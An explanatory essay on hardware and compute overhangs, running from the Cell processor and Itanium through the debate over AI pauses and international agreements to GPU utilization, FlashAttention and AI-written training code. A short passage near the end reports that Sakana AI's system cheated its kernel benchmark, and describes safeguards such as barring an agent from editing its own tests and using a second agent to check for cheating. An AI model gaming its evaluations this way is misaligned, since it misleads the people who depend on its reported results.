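Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 with a processor called Cell, developed with Toshiba and IBM. Cell combined one conventional core with several simpler ones for heavy arithmetic, six of which game developers could use. Each simple core had about the same peak speed as the main one, so a game that ran only on the main core used about a seventh of the available peak speed.

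Cell's simple cores could not read main memory directly. Each had its own 256-kilobyte store, so programmers had to divide their work into pieces that fit in it and schedule every transfer to and from main memory. Many studios also sold their games for Microsoft's Xbox 360, which had a more conventional processor, so they had little reason to redesign a game around Cell.

A few teams did adapt their software to Cell. Naughty Dog, a Sony-owned studio, said its 2007 game *Uncharted* used about a third of the simple cores' capacity and its 2009 sequel nearly all of it. Stanford University's Folding@home project released a program in March 2007 that used volunteers' consoles to simulate proteins, and six months later the network exceeded a thousand trillion operations per second, mostly thanks to the consoles. Sony returned to conventional cores for the PlayStation 4 in 2013. The skills and code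 that had made Cell fast were then of little use, and the remaining gap between Cell's capacity and what software used ended because Sony had replaced the hardware.

### Hardware that never found its software

Graphics chips are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often unused hardware turns out to be valuable. The Itanium processor, which Intel and Hewlett-Packard began developing in 1994 and started selling in 2001, is a contrasting case. It could start several instructions at once, but it relied on the compiler to find suitable groups of them before the program ran. Compilers often could not do this well, partly because they could not predict how long data would take to arrive from memory.

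Donald Knuth said in 2008 that Itanium's "wished-for compilers were basically impossible to write". Itanium also ran existing PC software slowly, while AMD's 64-bit processors, on sale from 2003, ran it at full speed. Intel shipped the last Itaniums in 2021. Programmers had twenty years to work with the chip, but ordinary software never got the expected gain.

An observer in 2001 could easily have called Itanium a large compute overhang. Finding out how often such judgments are right would require listing every new kind of processor from some period and following them all, much as Sherry and Thompson did for families of algorithms. Histories also leave out the opposite cases, in which nobody noticed a machine's useful capacity before it was scrapped. The cases here show that fast and slow releases both happen, but not how common either is.

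These cases suggest that the delay depends less on the size of the gap than on how many people have to change what they are doing and how soon they benefit from the change.

| Hardware | Size of the gap | Delay | What released the capacity | Speed of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for neural networks | Roughly 3- to 20-fold over tuned code on an ordinary processor, around 2008–2010 | About 1 year for specialists, 4 for the wider field | CUDA, ImageNet and AlexNet's win | A sudden gain in accuracy in 2012, then years of growth, mostly through spending |
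| GPUs for Bitcoin mining | 20- to 40-fold | Less than 2 years after Bitcoin began, and a few months after Mt. Gox opened | Free mining software and a rising price | Less than a year |
| The 386's 32-bit mode | No single ratio | About 10 years in mass-market software | Windows 95 | Several years, as users replaced old programs |
| Cell | Up to 7-fold in peak speed | Under a year for Folding@home, about 3 years for the best games | Redesign by specialist teams | Gradual and incomplete |
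| Itanium | Never demonstrated for ordinary software | No general release in 20 years | Nothing | None |

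## Whether halted technologies catch up, and the argument about pausing AI

In the cases so far, programmers were free to use new hardware but lacked the tools, the ideas or a good enough reason. A government could create a similar gap on purpose by banning companies from training more capable AI while chipmakers carried on as before. Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous, because progress would jump when the pause ended.

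Jeffrey Heninger set out this argument in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose a law stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lapses completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train models with far more compute than before. Capabilities then rise very quickly to the level they would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers get less time with each new generation of models than they would have had under steady progress, and society gets less time to adapt.

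Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of the argument in February 2023 to explain why it might be safer to build AGI soon. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", where "takeoff" means the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. LessWrong readers debated this passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman also suggested in the essay that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast training compute grows.

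One reader thought Altman had it backwards, because developers in 2023 could still have increased training compute a great deal, so an AGI that arrived soon would have left plenty of room for rapid scaling. Another reader thought Altman was comparing AGI arriving soon with a delay in AI research. After ten more years of progress in chips, an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "AGI in ten years" could mean ten years of steady work, or ten years without research followed by quick success. Altman's argument is mainly an objection to the second scenario.

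### A search for precedents

Heninger looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input kept improving. He wanted a clear trend that stopped and then, because of the better inputs, resumed much faster until it was back on the old line. He went through several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track production costs and quantities, and from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of technological progress. He found no good examples there or among products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

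The closest match was the land speed record. It rose from 134 mph in 1922 to about 370 mph in August 1939, or roughly 14 mph a year, before the Second World War stopped the attempts. John Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947 in the same car he had driven before the war, and nobody beat that for 16 years. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 mph, and the record reached 601 mph by the end of 1965 before progress stopped again. At the prewar pace it would have been about 730 mph by then.

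This does look like an overhang, though if we count from when private buyers could get jet engines, it lasted about five years rather than 24. Heninger also points out that few people had much at stake. The most expensive record-breaking cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and in a more important field someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

Heninger's example of nuclear power relies on what people expect would happen if safety rules were lifted, because regulators have not lifted them. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter rules reversed the trend. If the 1963–1966 trend had continued to 2023, reactors would now cost about a millionth as much as they do. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut costs tenfold, and none of them expects a millionfold drop. But the trend covers only four years, which is a poor basis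 for a sixty-year forecast.

Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after it ended than before it began, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to produce. However, Heninger could find no usable data on production costs, and the Great Depression may also have reduced drinking.

Optical cables fit the pattern on the graph best. Their capacity stalled and then jumped back to the earlier trend, because one generation of the technology needed three separate changes to work together. Heninger set this case aside because the obstacle was technical, and he was studying the effects of policy. The case is more relevant to Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 scenario, in which AI, too, is delayed by missing ideas.

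The survey's main weakness is that it doesn't establish how many technologies went through an imposed halt that later ended completely. If only a handful did, the lack of clear catch-up among hundreds of graphs mostly shows that such halts are rare. Heninger did find many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is some evidence against automatic catch-up.

### Chips that improve anyway

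AI may also differ from most of these technologies because much of its progress comes from training with more compute, which may keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. Progress in other technologies usually comes from work on the technology itself, so when that work stops, little builds up for engineers to exploit later. The land speed record was an exception, since air forces and airlines paid for the jet engine. It was the only case Heninger found in which growth was faster after an imposed pause than before it.

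Heninger answers that fast cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A pause in AI would therefore slow chip development too. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, extends this to every input, arguing that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field.

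Commenters on the post were unconvinced, noting that Nvidia had developed its chips for video games and that companies would still need chips to run existing models. One commenter calculated how much more effective compute a developer could use after a three-year pause, assuming that chips improved fourfold a year, algorithms improved at least as fast, and budgets doubled every year. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with estimates of past growth. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4-fold a year for the speed of chips in leading training runs and a common estimate of threefold a year for algorithms.

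| Source of growth over three years | Commenter's figure | With estimates of past growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 64 | 2.7 |
| Better algorithms | 64 | 27 |
| Larger budgets | 8 | 8 |
| Total | About 32,000 | About 600 |

The commenter's figure for chips is much too high. The commenter assumed three new generations of Nvidia's top gaming card in three years, but Nvidia took more than two years to release the first. A factor of 600 would still be a very large jump if developers could use it all at once. Most of that factor comes from algorithms and budgets rather than chips, so the size of the jump depends heavily on whether the pause also stops algorithmic progress and budget growth.

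### When the argument holds

In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman gives two requirements for a jump. Developers must be able to catch up to where they would have been without the limit, and the limit must end suddenly or fail because someone evades it. Catching up requires that chip supply keeps growing, that research on algorithms continues, and that developers can scale up their training runs quickly.

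If a pause banned only the training of larger models, chip supply would probably keep growing, because companies could keep using enormous numbers of chips to run existing models for customers. Demand from video games would now contribute little to that growth, since data-centre chips bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. A ban broad enough to make investors give up on AI would reduce chip supply much more.

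Algorithms would also keep improving if the pause covered only the largest training runs. Researchers could still test ideas on smaller models, and hobbyists could still make existing models run faster. Progress would probably be somewhat slower because, as Stein-Perlman notes, some improvements become possible or worthwhile only at large scale.

Scaling up in one jump is harder than scaling up gradually. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the same lab completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. History supports this, since researchers needed years of engineering after AlexNet before they could train on thousands of GPUs at once. Heninger adds that investors might return quickly after a ban, while researchers who had moved to other fields would take longer to replace.

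Governments also rarely lift restrictions all at once. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter today than they were before 1974. An agreement between rival states could fail much more abruptly than a domestic law, because either side might start racing as soon as it suspected the other of cheating.

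Some recent proposals for slowing AI would leave a great deal of compute ready for such a race. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government could enforce a temporary pause by making AI companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. Soon after the cap ended, the company could take those chips back and more than triple the compute it spends on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year. They want governments to use that time to prepare something more durable.

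### Would a jump cancel the benefit?

Even if progress jumped after a pause, the pause might have been worthwhile. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause gives researchers extra time before the jump, and that the jump does harm only to the extent that progress is faster than it would have been without the pause.

Suppose AI would have taken two years to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, but takes only six months after a five-year pause. Researchers lose 18 months of work with the most advanced models but gain 60 months with weaker ones. They end up worse off only if a month with the advanced models is worth more than 3.3 months with the weaker ones (60 ÷ 18). People who think safety research depends on access to powerful models may well believe it is. The post's author doubts that developers could use up a large overhang within a few months.

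Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute Altman's conclusion more directly in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that racing would not prevent an overhang. If the first very capable AI needed a large share of the world's computers, it might soon find algorithms that let thousands of copies run on the same machines. If training were the bottleneck, the training hardware could run copies as soon as training ended. They also think it makes no sense to race when nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its developers intend.

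Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. According to a later note on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This buildup is a good reason to doubt that worry about an overhang guided OpenAI's strategy, but it does not make the argument wrong. Altman could reply that if chips are already in use for the largest possible training runs, there is less room for a later jump. That reply fails if better algorithms could get much more out of the same chips, because then every additional chip makes the eventual jump larger.

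Other company leaders oppose a pause for different reasons. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But he now favours slowing down.

### Proposals that limit chips, algorithms or both

If an overhang comes from chips and algorithms that improve during a pause, governments could limit those too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China do much of this. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, move every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities, and prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

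Scher and colleagues say they would rather not restrict research, but they think a limit on compute would fail unless research were restricted too. If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts both limits and adds that, if dangerous models already existed, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training.

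The agreement would still leave an overhang, because it tracks new chips instead of banning them and lets existing ones keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement might therefore build superintelligence before others could react. Without the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more. The agreement allows the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to stop violations.

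*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a moratorium on making new AI chips. It treats limits on existing chips and on algorithm research as useful additions that may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would improve 59,000-fold in ten years. The moratorium alone could cause such a long delay only if progress in algorithms slowed greatly once researchers stopped getting more compute.

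Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would do nearly the opposite. The United States and China would hold back better algorithms from about 2030 but keep building data centres, then pause all frontier development from 2035 to 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons for this choice. Inspectors can watch data centres, whereas algorithms leak. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text.

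The co-author calls the resulting overhang "dry tinder" and concedes that if the deal collapsed, it could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. Under the plan, each country would guard against this by putting its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, both sides would destroy these data centres and fall back on smaller agreed stocks of chips.

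Tom Davidson estimated the danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, about five times faster. Each 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them immediately.

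Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China might have only days to choose between a race in which both countries kept their data centres and an attack after which both lost them, along with most of their chip factories and robots.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing compute weakens a pause. Two countries stop at different levels, with the follower six months behind. At first, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of compute doubling every six months, the follower would need less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond and need to spend more on monitoring, until the agreement cost more than it was worth. In Gan's illustrative example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

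Both limits are well short of Plan A's five-year pause, but Gan assumes much faster growth in compute than the plan does for those years. Compute grows about ninefold in Gan's first 18.9 months. The same growth would take nearly five years at the middle of the range Davidson quotes from the plan for 2034 to 2040.

Davidson leans toward freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, although better software is more likely to leak to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read. Governments that started this way could add chips later if software proved more dangerous, whereas those that started by adding chips would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course.

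## How fully AI chips are used and how fast better code helps

If governments froze the supply of chips, AI could keep improving only as fast as software got more out of the existing ones. Better algorithms would provide some of that gain. Engineers could also run today's algorithms closer to the chips' full speed and put idle chips to work. The room for these two gains is easier to measure than the room for better algorithms, because every chip has a known top speed.

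### How to calculate utilization

In training, utilization is the number of operations the model needed, divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time:

utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chips × peak speed × time).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6. For every token of training text, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some of the work in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, but this is a small share of the total unless the texts are very long.

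*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the numbers for a worked example. Beam, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, is a "mixture of experts" model. It sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second.

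- The model needed 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- The chips could have performed 6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.89 million seconds = 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

Utilization over the whole period was therefore about 13%. Reflection measured 21% while training ran smoothly, but the job stopped and restarted 103 times, and typically took 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of full speed. This lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the 13% calculated above.

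Some of the loss was easy to recover. Before the last fifth of training, Reflection made several fixes, such as better detection of failing hardware. The productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%, so the same chips did about a quarter more training in the same time.

### Reported figures and the ceiling

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* lists FLOPs utilization of 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 46% for Google's PaLM. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The newest published figures are lower. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% over a 23-day phase of training and about 8% in a later phase.

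| Model | Chips | Utilization | Largest possible gain from perfect execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Nvidia V100s | 21% | 4.8-fold |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 Google TPU v4s | 46% | 2.2-fold |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Nvidia H100s | 38–43% | 2.3- to 2.6-fold |
| EngGPT2 (March 2026) | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% | 4.8-fold |
| Beam (November 2026) | 6,144 Nvidia GB300s | 18–21% | 4.8- to 5.6-fold |

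The last column follows from the definition. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so a run at 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) as fast while performing the same operations at the same precision.

The practical limit is lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, describes 35–50% utilization as the healthy range for training. It found that utilization averaged only about 20% on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters over two weeks. Reaching 50% would have made those jobs 2.5 times faster. However, only about a fifth of the work on the clusters reported its utilization, and some of those reports were wrong. One job running at 26% reported 54% because its software had miscounted the model's operations.

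Utilization has not risen steadily since GPT-3, partly because chips' arithmetic has sped up more than their memory and the links between them. Larger models also must be spread over more chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that communication can take 10–15% of the time on 64 GPUs. If the GPUs are arranged in a four-stage pipeline, they can spend another 15–25% of the time waiting for work at the start and end of each batch.

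A mixture of experts makes communication between chips harder, since tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the right sub-networks, but it needs far fewer operations per token. A better algorithm may therefore lower utilization, and a company that abandoned the design to keep its chips busier could end up needing more chips. The leading labs rarely publish their utilization, so it may be considerably higher than Beam's.

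A chip's peak speed also depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, and Nvidia's newest chips also handle 4-bit numbers. Reflection trained Beam mostly in 16 bits, so 8-bit arithmetic could have roughly doubled the peak speed. Rounding errors make 8-bit training risky, and Reflection kept the most sensitive calculations in 32 bits.

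### Why generating text uses less of a chip

The speed of generating text depends mainly on how fast a chip can load the model's weights from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second and must do about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak 16-bit speed. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and each new token uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. With a single user, the chip therefore runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

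Serving 100 users together raises this to about a third, and around 300 users could in theory use the chip fully. Memory usually runs out first, because the chip must also store and reread a KV cache for each user, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. Users cannot share these results unless their texts begin the same way. In one test in *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026), eight GPUs running a 70-billion-parameter model could handle 324 texts of about 8,000 tokens at once. Spreading a model over more chips leaves more of each chip's memory for these caches, which allows larger batches.

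Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip must load, so a single user's text can arrive up to twice as fast. It also frees memory for more users. If the arithmetic stays in 16 bits, about 150 users are in theory enough to use the chip's full computing capacity.

Generation now takes up a large part of training too. After Beam's initial training, Reflection improved the model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. This used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, roughly twice the chip time of the initial training. Around four-fifths of the GPUs generated attempts, and the rest updated the model. If other developers are also spending more of training on generation, average utilization may fall even as their code gets better.

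### Idle AI chips

University clusters provide some of the clearest evidence of idle capacity. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 GPUs at a university for ten days in late 2024. On average, programs used 29% of the GPUs' processing units. Yet researchers typically waited nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, because the cluster reserved a whole GPU for each job, even if the job used little of it. Most of the reserved time went to chemistry and chemical engineering, so the study is better evidence about shared scientific computers than about AI companies.

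*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied 756 GPUs at an academic AI cluster in February and March 2026. During jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had no program loaded for another 24%, for instance because the job was still downloading a model. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing, often while it waited for data. Interactive work wastes even more GPU time. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that people who ran code a few lines at a time were using only about 15% of the GPUs they had reserved. As on Flautner's desktops, people were probably thinking during much of the idle time.

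Companies also have idle chips, and better software can free up some of them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's cloud service used 17.7% of a fleet of 30,000 GPUs for rarely used models that received 1.35% of requests. Earlier software could share a GPU among several models but switched between them only after finishing a request. Requests took about 17 seconds, and a model that received one every 27 seconds was busy nearly half the time, so each GPU could serve only two or three models. Aegaeon made switching fast enough for a GPU to change models between tokens and serve up to seven. For a group of a few dozen models, this cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213.

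That is a 5.6-fold gain, but only for one kind of work. If Alibaba achieved the same saving for all its rarely used models, it would free about 15% of the fleet (17.7% × 82%). Spare chips can also be hard to use. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's records which found many idle GPUs, but they were scattered across machines, short of matching processors or held by users' reservations.

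Other chips are idle for reasons that software cannot fix. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to plug them into.

In November 2026 a surplus also appeared in the rental market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they no longer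 needed.

The surplus did not extend to every kind of cluster. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk saying that rents for large clusters with fast links were rising sharply. His company SpaceX rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in high prices. If he is right, the spare chips were poorly suited to training a large model but could still run copies of a finished one, which is the use Shulman and Sandberg had in mind for spare hardware in 2010.

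At these rents, inefficient software costs far more in AI than in desktop computing. The spare cores in an office computer cost their owner perhaps a few hundred dollars, once, and few Word users would have paid anything for a 10% faster program. At $10 an hour per GPU, a cluster the size of Reflection's costs about $1.5 million a day. Reflection's engineers noticed that one small kernel took up so much of each chip that it delayed communication with other chips. Replacing it with a ready-made alternative made each training step 10% shorter, which would save about $3 million over the whole run at those rents.

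### FlashAttention

For several years, AI developers missed a large improvement to attention, even with incentives like these. In its standard form, attention compares every token in a text with every other. For a text of 8,000 tokens, that produces a table of 64 million scores, and a model makes many such tables in every layer. The program turns each row of scores into percentages and uses them as weights to average information about the tokens.

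Until 2022, programs usually wrote the whole table to the GPU's main memory, read it back to calculate the percentages, wrote those out and read them again. The arithmetic units spent much of this time waiting. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts from 2021, called the general problem a "processing overhang", because chips could calculate faster than they could move data. It suggested that faster memory would let chips use this spare speed.

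In May 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford released FlashAttention, which released much of it with software alone. It gives the same answer, apart from rounding, without ever storing the full table:

1. The program loads a block of data into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and calculates the scores for that block only.
2. Turning scores into percentages seems to require the total of the whole row. The program keeps a running total for each row instead, along with the largest score so far to prevent numerical overflow, and rescales its earlier results when these change.
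3. It adds the block's contribution to the weighted average, throws the scores away and loads the next block.
4. Training needs the scores again when the program works backward through the network. Because it saved only the final answer and a summary of each row, it recalculates the scores block by block, which is faster than fetching them from main memory.

In a test with a medium-sized version of GPT-2, FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than the standard method but moved only 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3. Attention ran 5.7 times faster. The whole training run was about 1.7 times faster than with Nvidia's own training software. With another model, BERT, the gain was only 15% over the record training time, which had been set using heavily tuned code.

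Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and GPUs already had the fast memory that FlashAttention uses, so the gap lasted about five years. Two Nvidia engineers had published the running-total method in 2018. Attention had mattered less when models read only a few hundred tokens at a time, and combining all the steps meant writing difficult low-level code by hand. Once the code existed, it spread quickly, and PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, included it in March 2023.

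New chips have since reopened the gap between actual and peak speed. Dao's FlashAttention-2, from 2023, reached up to 73% of peak speed on Nvidia's A100 but only about 35% on the newer H100. FlashAttention-3 raised the H100 figure to 75% in July 2024, nearly two years after the chip went on sale.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a particular reason to use its chips well. American export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling H100s to China, so Nvidia offered the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but less than half the bandwidth between chips in the same machine. In 2024 DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that needed a lot of communication between chips.

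DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four machines. They arranged the work so that chips could process one batch of data while sending another, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. They wrote parts of this in a language close to the chip's own instructions. They also did most of the matrix multiplication in 8 bits, and found in smaller tests that this changed the model's error by less than 0.25%.

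DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours for the main training. The formula gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek later reported 39%, which also counts the operations used for attention. The 343 trillion figure is 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

By Meta's figures, the largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and took 30.8 million H100-hours to train on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 341 trillion operations per second for each chip, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek needed about a twelfth as much chip time because its model's design required about a twelfth as many operations. Its engineering made up for slow links and a model that was hard to run efficiently, but it did not get more arithmetic out of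 each chip than Meta did.

### AI systems that write faster code

AI systems now do some of this engineering. In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores them with automatic tests, and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. According to VentureBeat, much of that capacity had been "stranded" on machines that had run out of one resource, such as memory, while their processors were still free.

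AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, and a 32% speedup for an attention kernel. The faster multiplication cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. In a well-tuned system, speeding up any single kernel may not save much more than 1%. Improvements of that size are still worth having at Google's scale, but it would take about 70 of them to double the training speed.

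AI systems can also rewrite the whole program. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write new training software from scratch for each of seven combinations of model and chip. General-purpose software such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM has to work for many models and machines, which makes it slower for any particular one. The agent's versions were 4.7% to 33.2% faster than the established software. The agent's kernels for attention and matrix multiplication only matched the best human-written ones, so the speedup probably came mainly from the code around them.

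He and colleagues estimate that a 10% improvement in training performance would be worth at least $70 billion a year, based on about $700 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Their estimate is too high because much of that infrastructure runs finished models instead of training new ones.

Much larger speedups usually start from slow code. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks them to make it faster. It reported an average speedup of about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The models had clearly become much better programmers, but software that experts have tuned for years is unlikely to speed up 52-fold. Leiserson's 53,000-fold speedup also started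 from a program that no expert would have used.

### Programming effort and the cost of checking

A shortage of skilled programming was one of the main things that slowed multicore software, and AI has greatly reduced that shortage for some kinds of work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, supported by a team, led the work for about three and a half months. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or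 two.

With today's tools, programmers might have written the parallel versions of PostgreSQL and Python in months. But Python's developers also had to avoid breaking other people's programs and slowing down single-threaded ones, and faster programming would have helped less with that.

The rewrites also had an advantage that new software lacks, because the old program showed what the new one should do. To use this advantage, He and colleagues required their agent to first reproduce the results of trusted training software bit for bit. The agent could then change the order or precision of the arithmetic, as long as the model learned equally well. By contrast, agents in the earlier VibeTensor project built an AI programming library without such a reference, and the library ran 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch.

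AI systems may also pass a test without doing the job. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced kernels that its AI had made 10 to 100 times faster, then acknowledged within days that the system had found ways to cheat the evaluation. One kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. He and colleagues therefore stopped their agent from editing its own tests and had a second agent look for cheating.

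Checking training software is especially expensive because an error may only show up after a long run, much as timing errors in multicore programs could stay hidden through heavy testing. He and colleagues put only three of their seven programs through long training runs, and the largest model in those runs had a billion parameters. Finding errors that appear only with hundreds of billions of parameters and thousands of chips would require tests at that scale. Even widely used kernels can contain errors. Reflection found one in the newest version of FlashAttention while moving to Blackwell chips, and changed the dimensions of Beam's attention partly to avoid it.

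A full-scale test on a cluster like Reflection's would cost around $1.5 million a day at late-2026 rental prices, and the chips couldn't be used for anything else during the test. An AI might write a faster training program in a few days, but a careful company would probably test it on larger and larger models before trusting it with an expensive run.

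## Estimates of algorithmic progress in AI

Better code can speed up a training run at 40% utilization by a factor of at most 2.5. Nobody knows a comparable limit for algorithms, so researchers look at how fast algorithms have improved. They usually measure algorithmic progress by how many fewer operations a model needs over time to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's accuracy with a third of the operations, algorithms have improved threefold, and existing chips can do three times as much of that work.

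### Matching an old result with less compute

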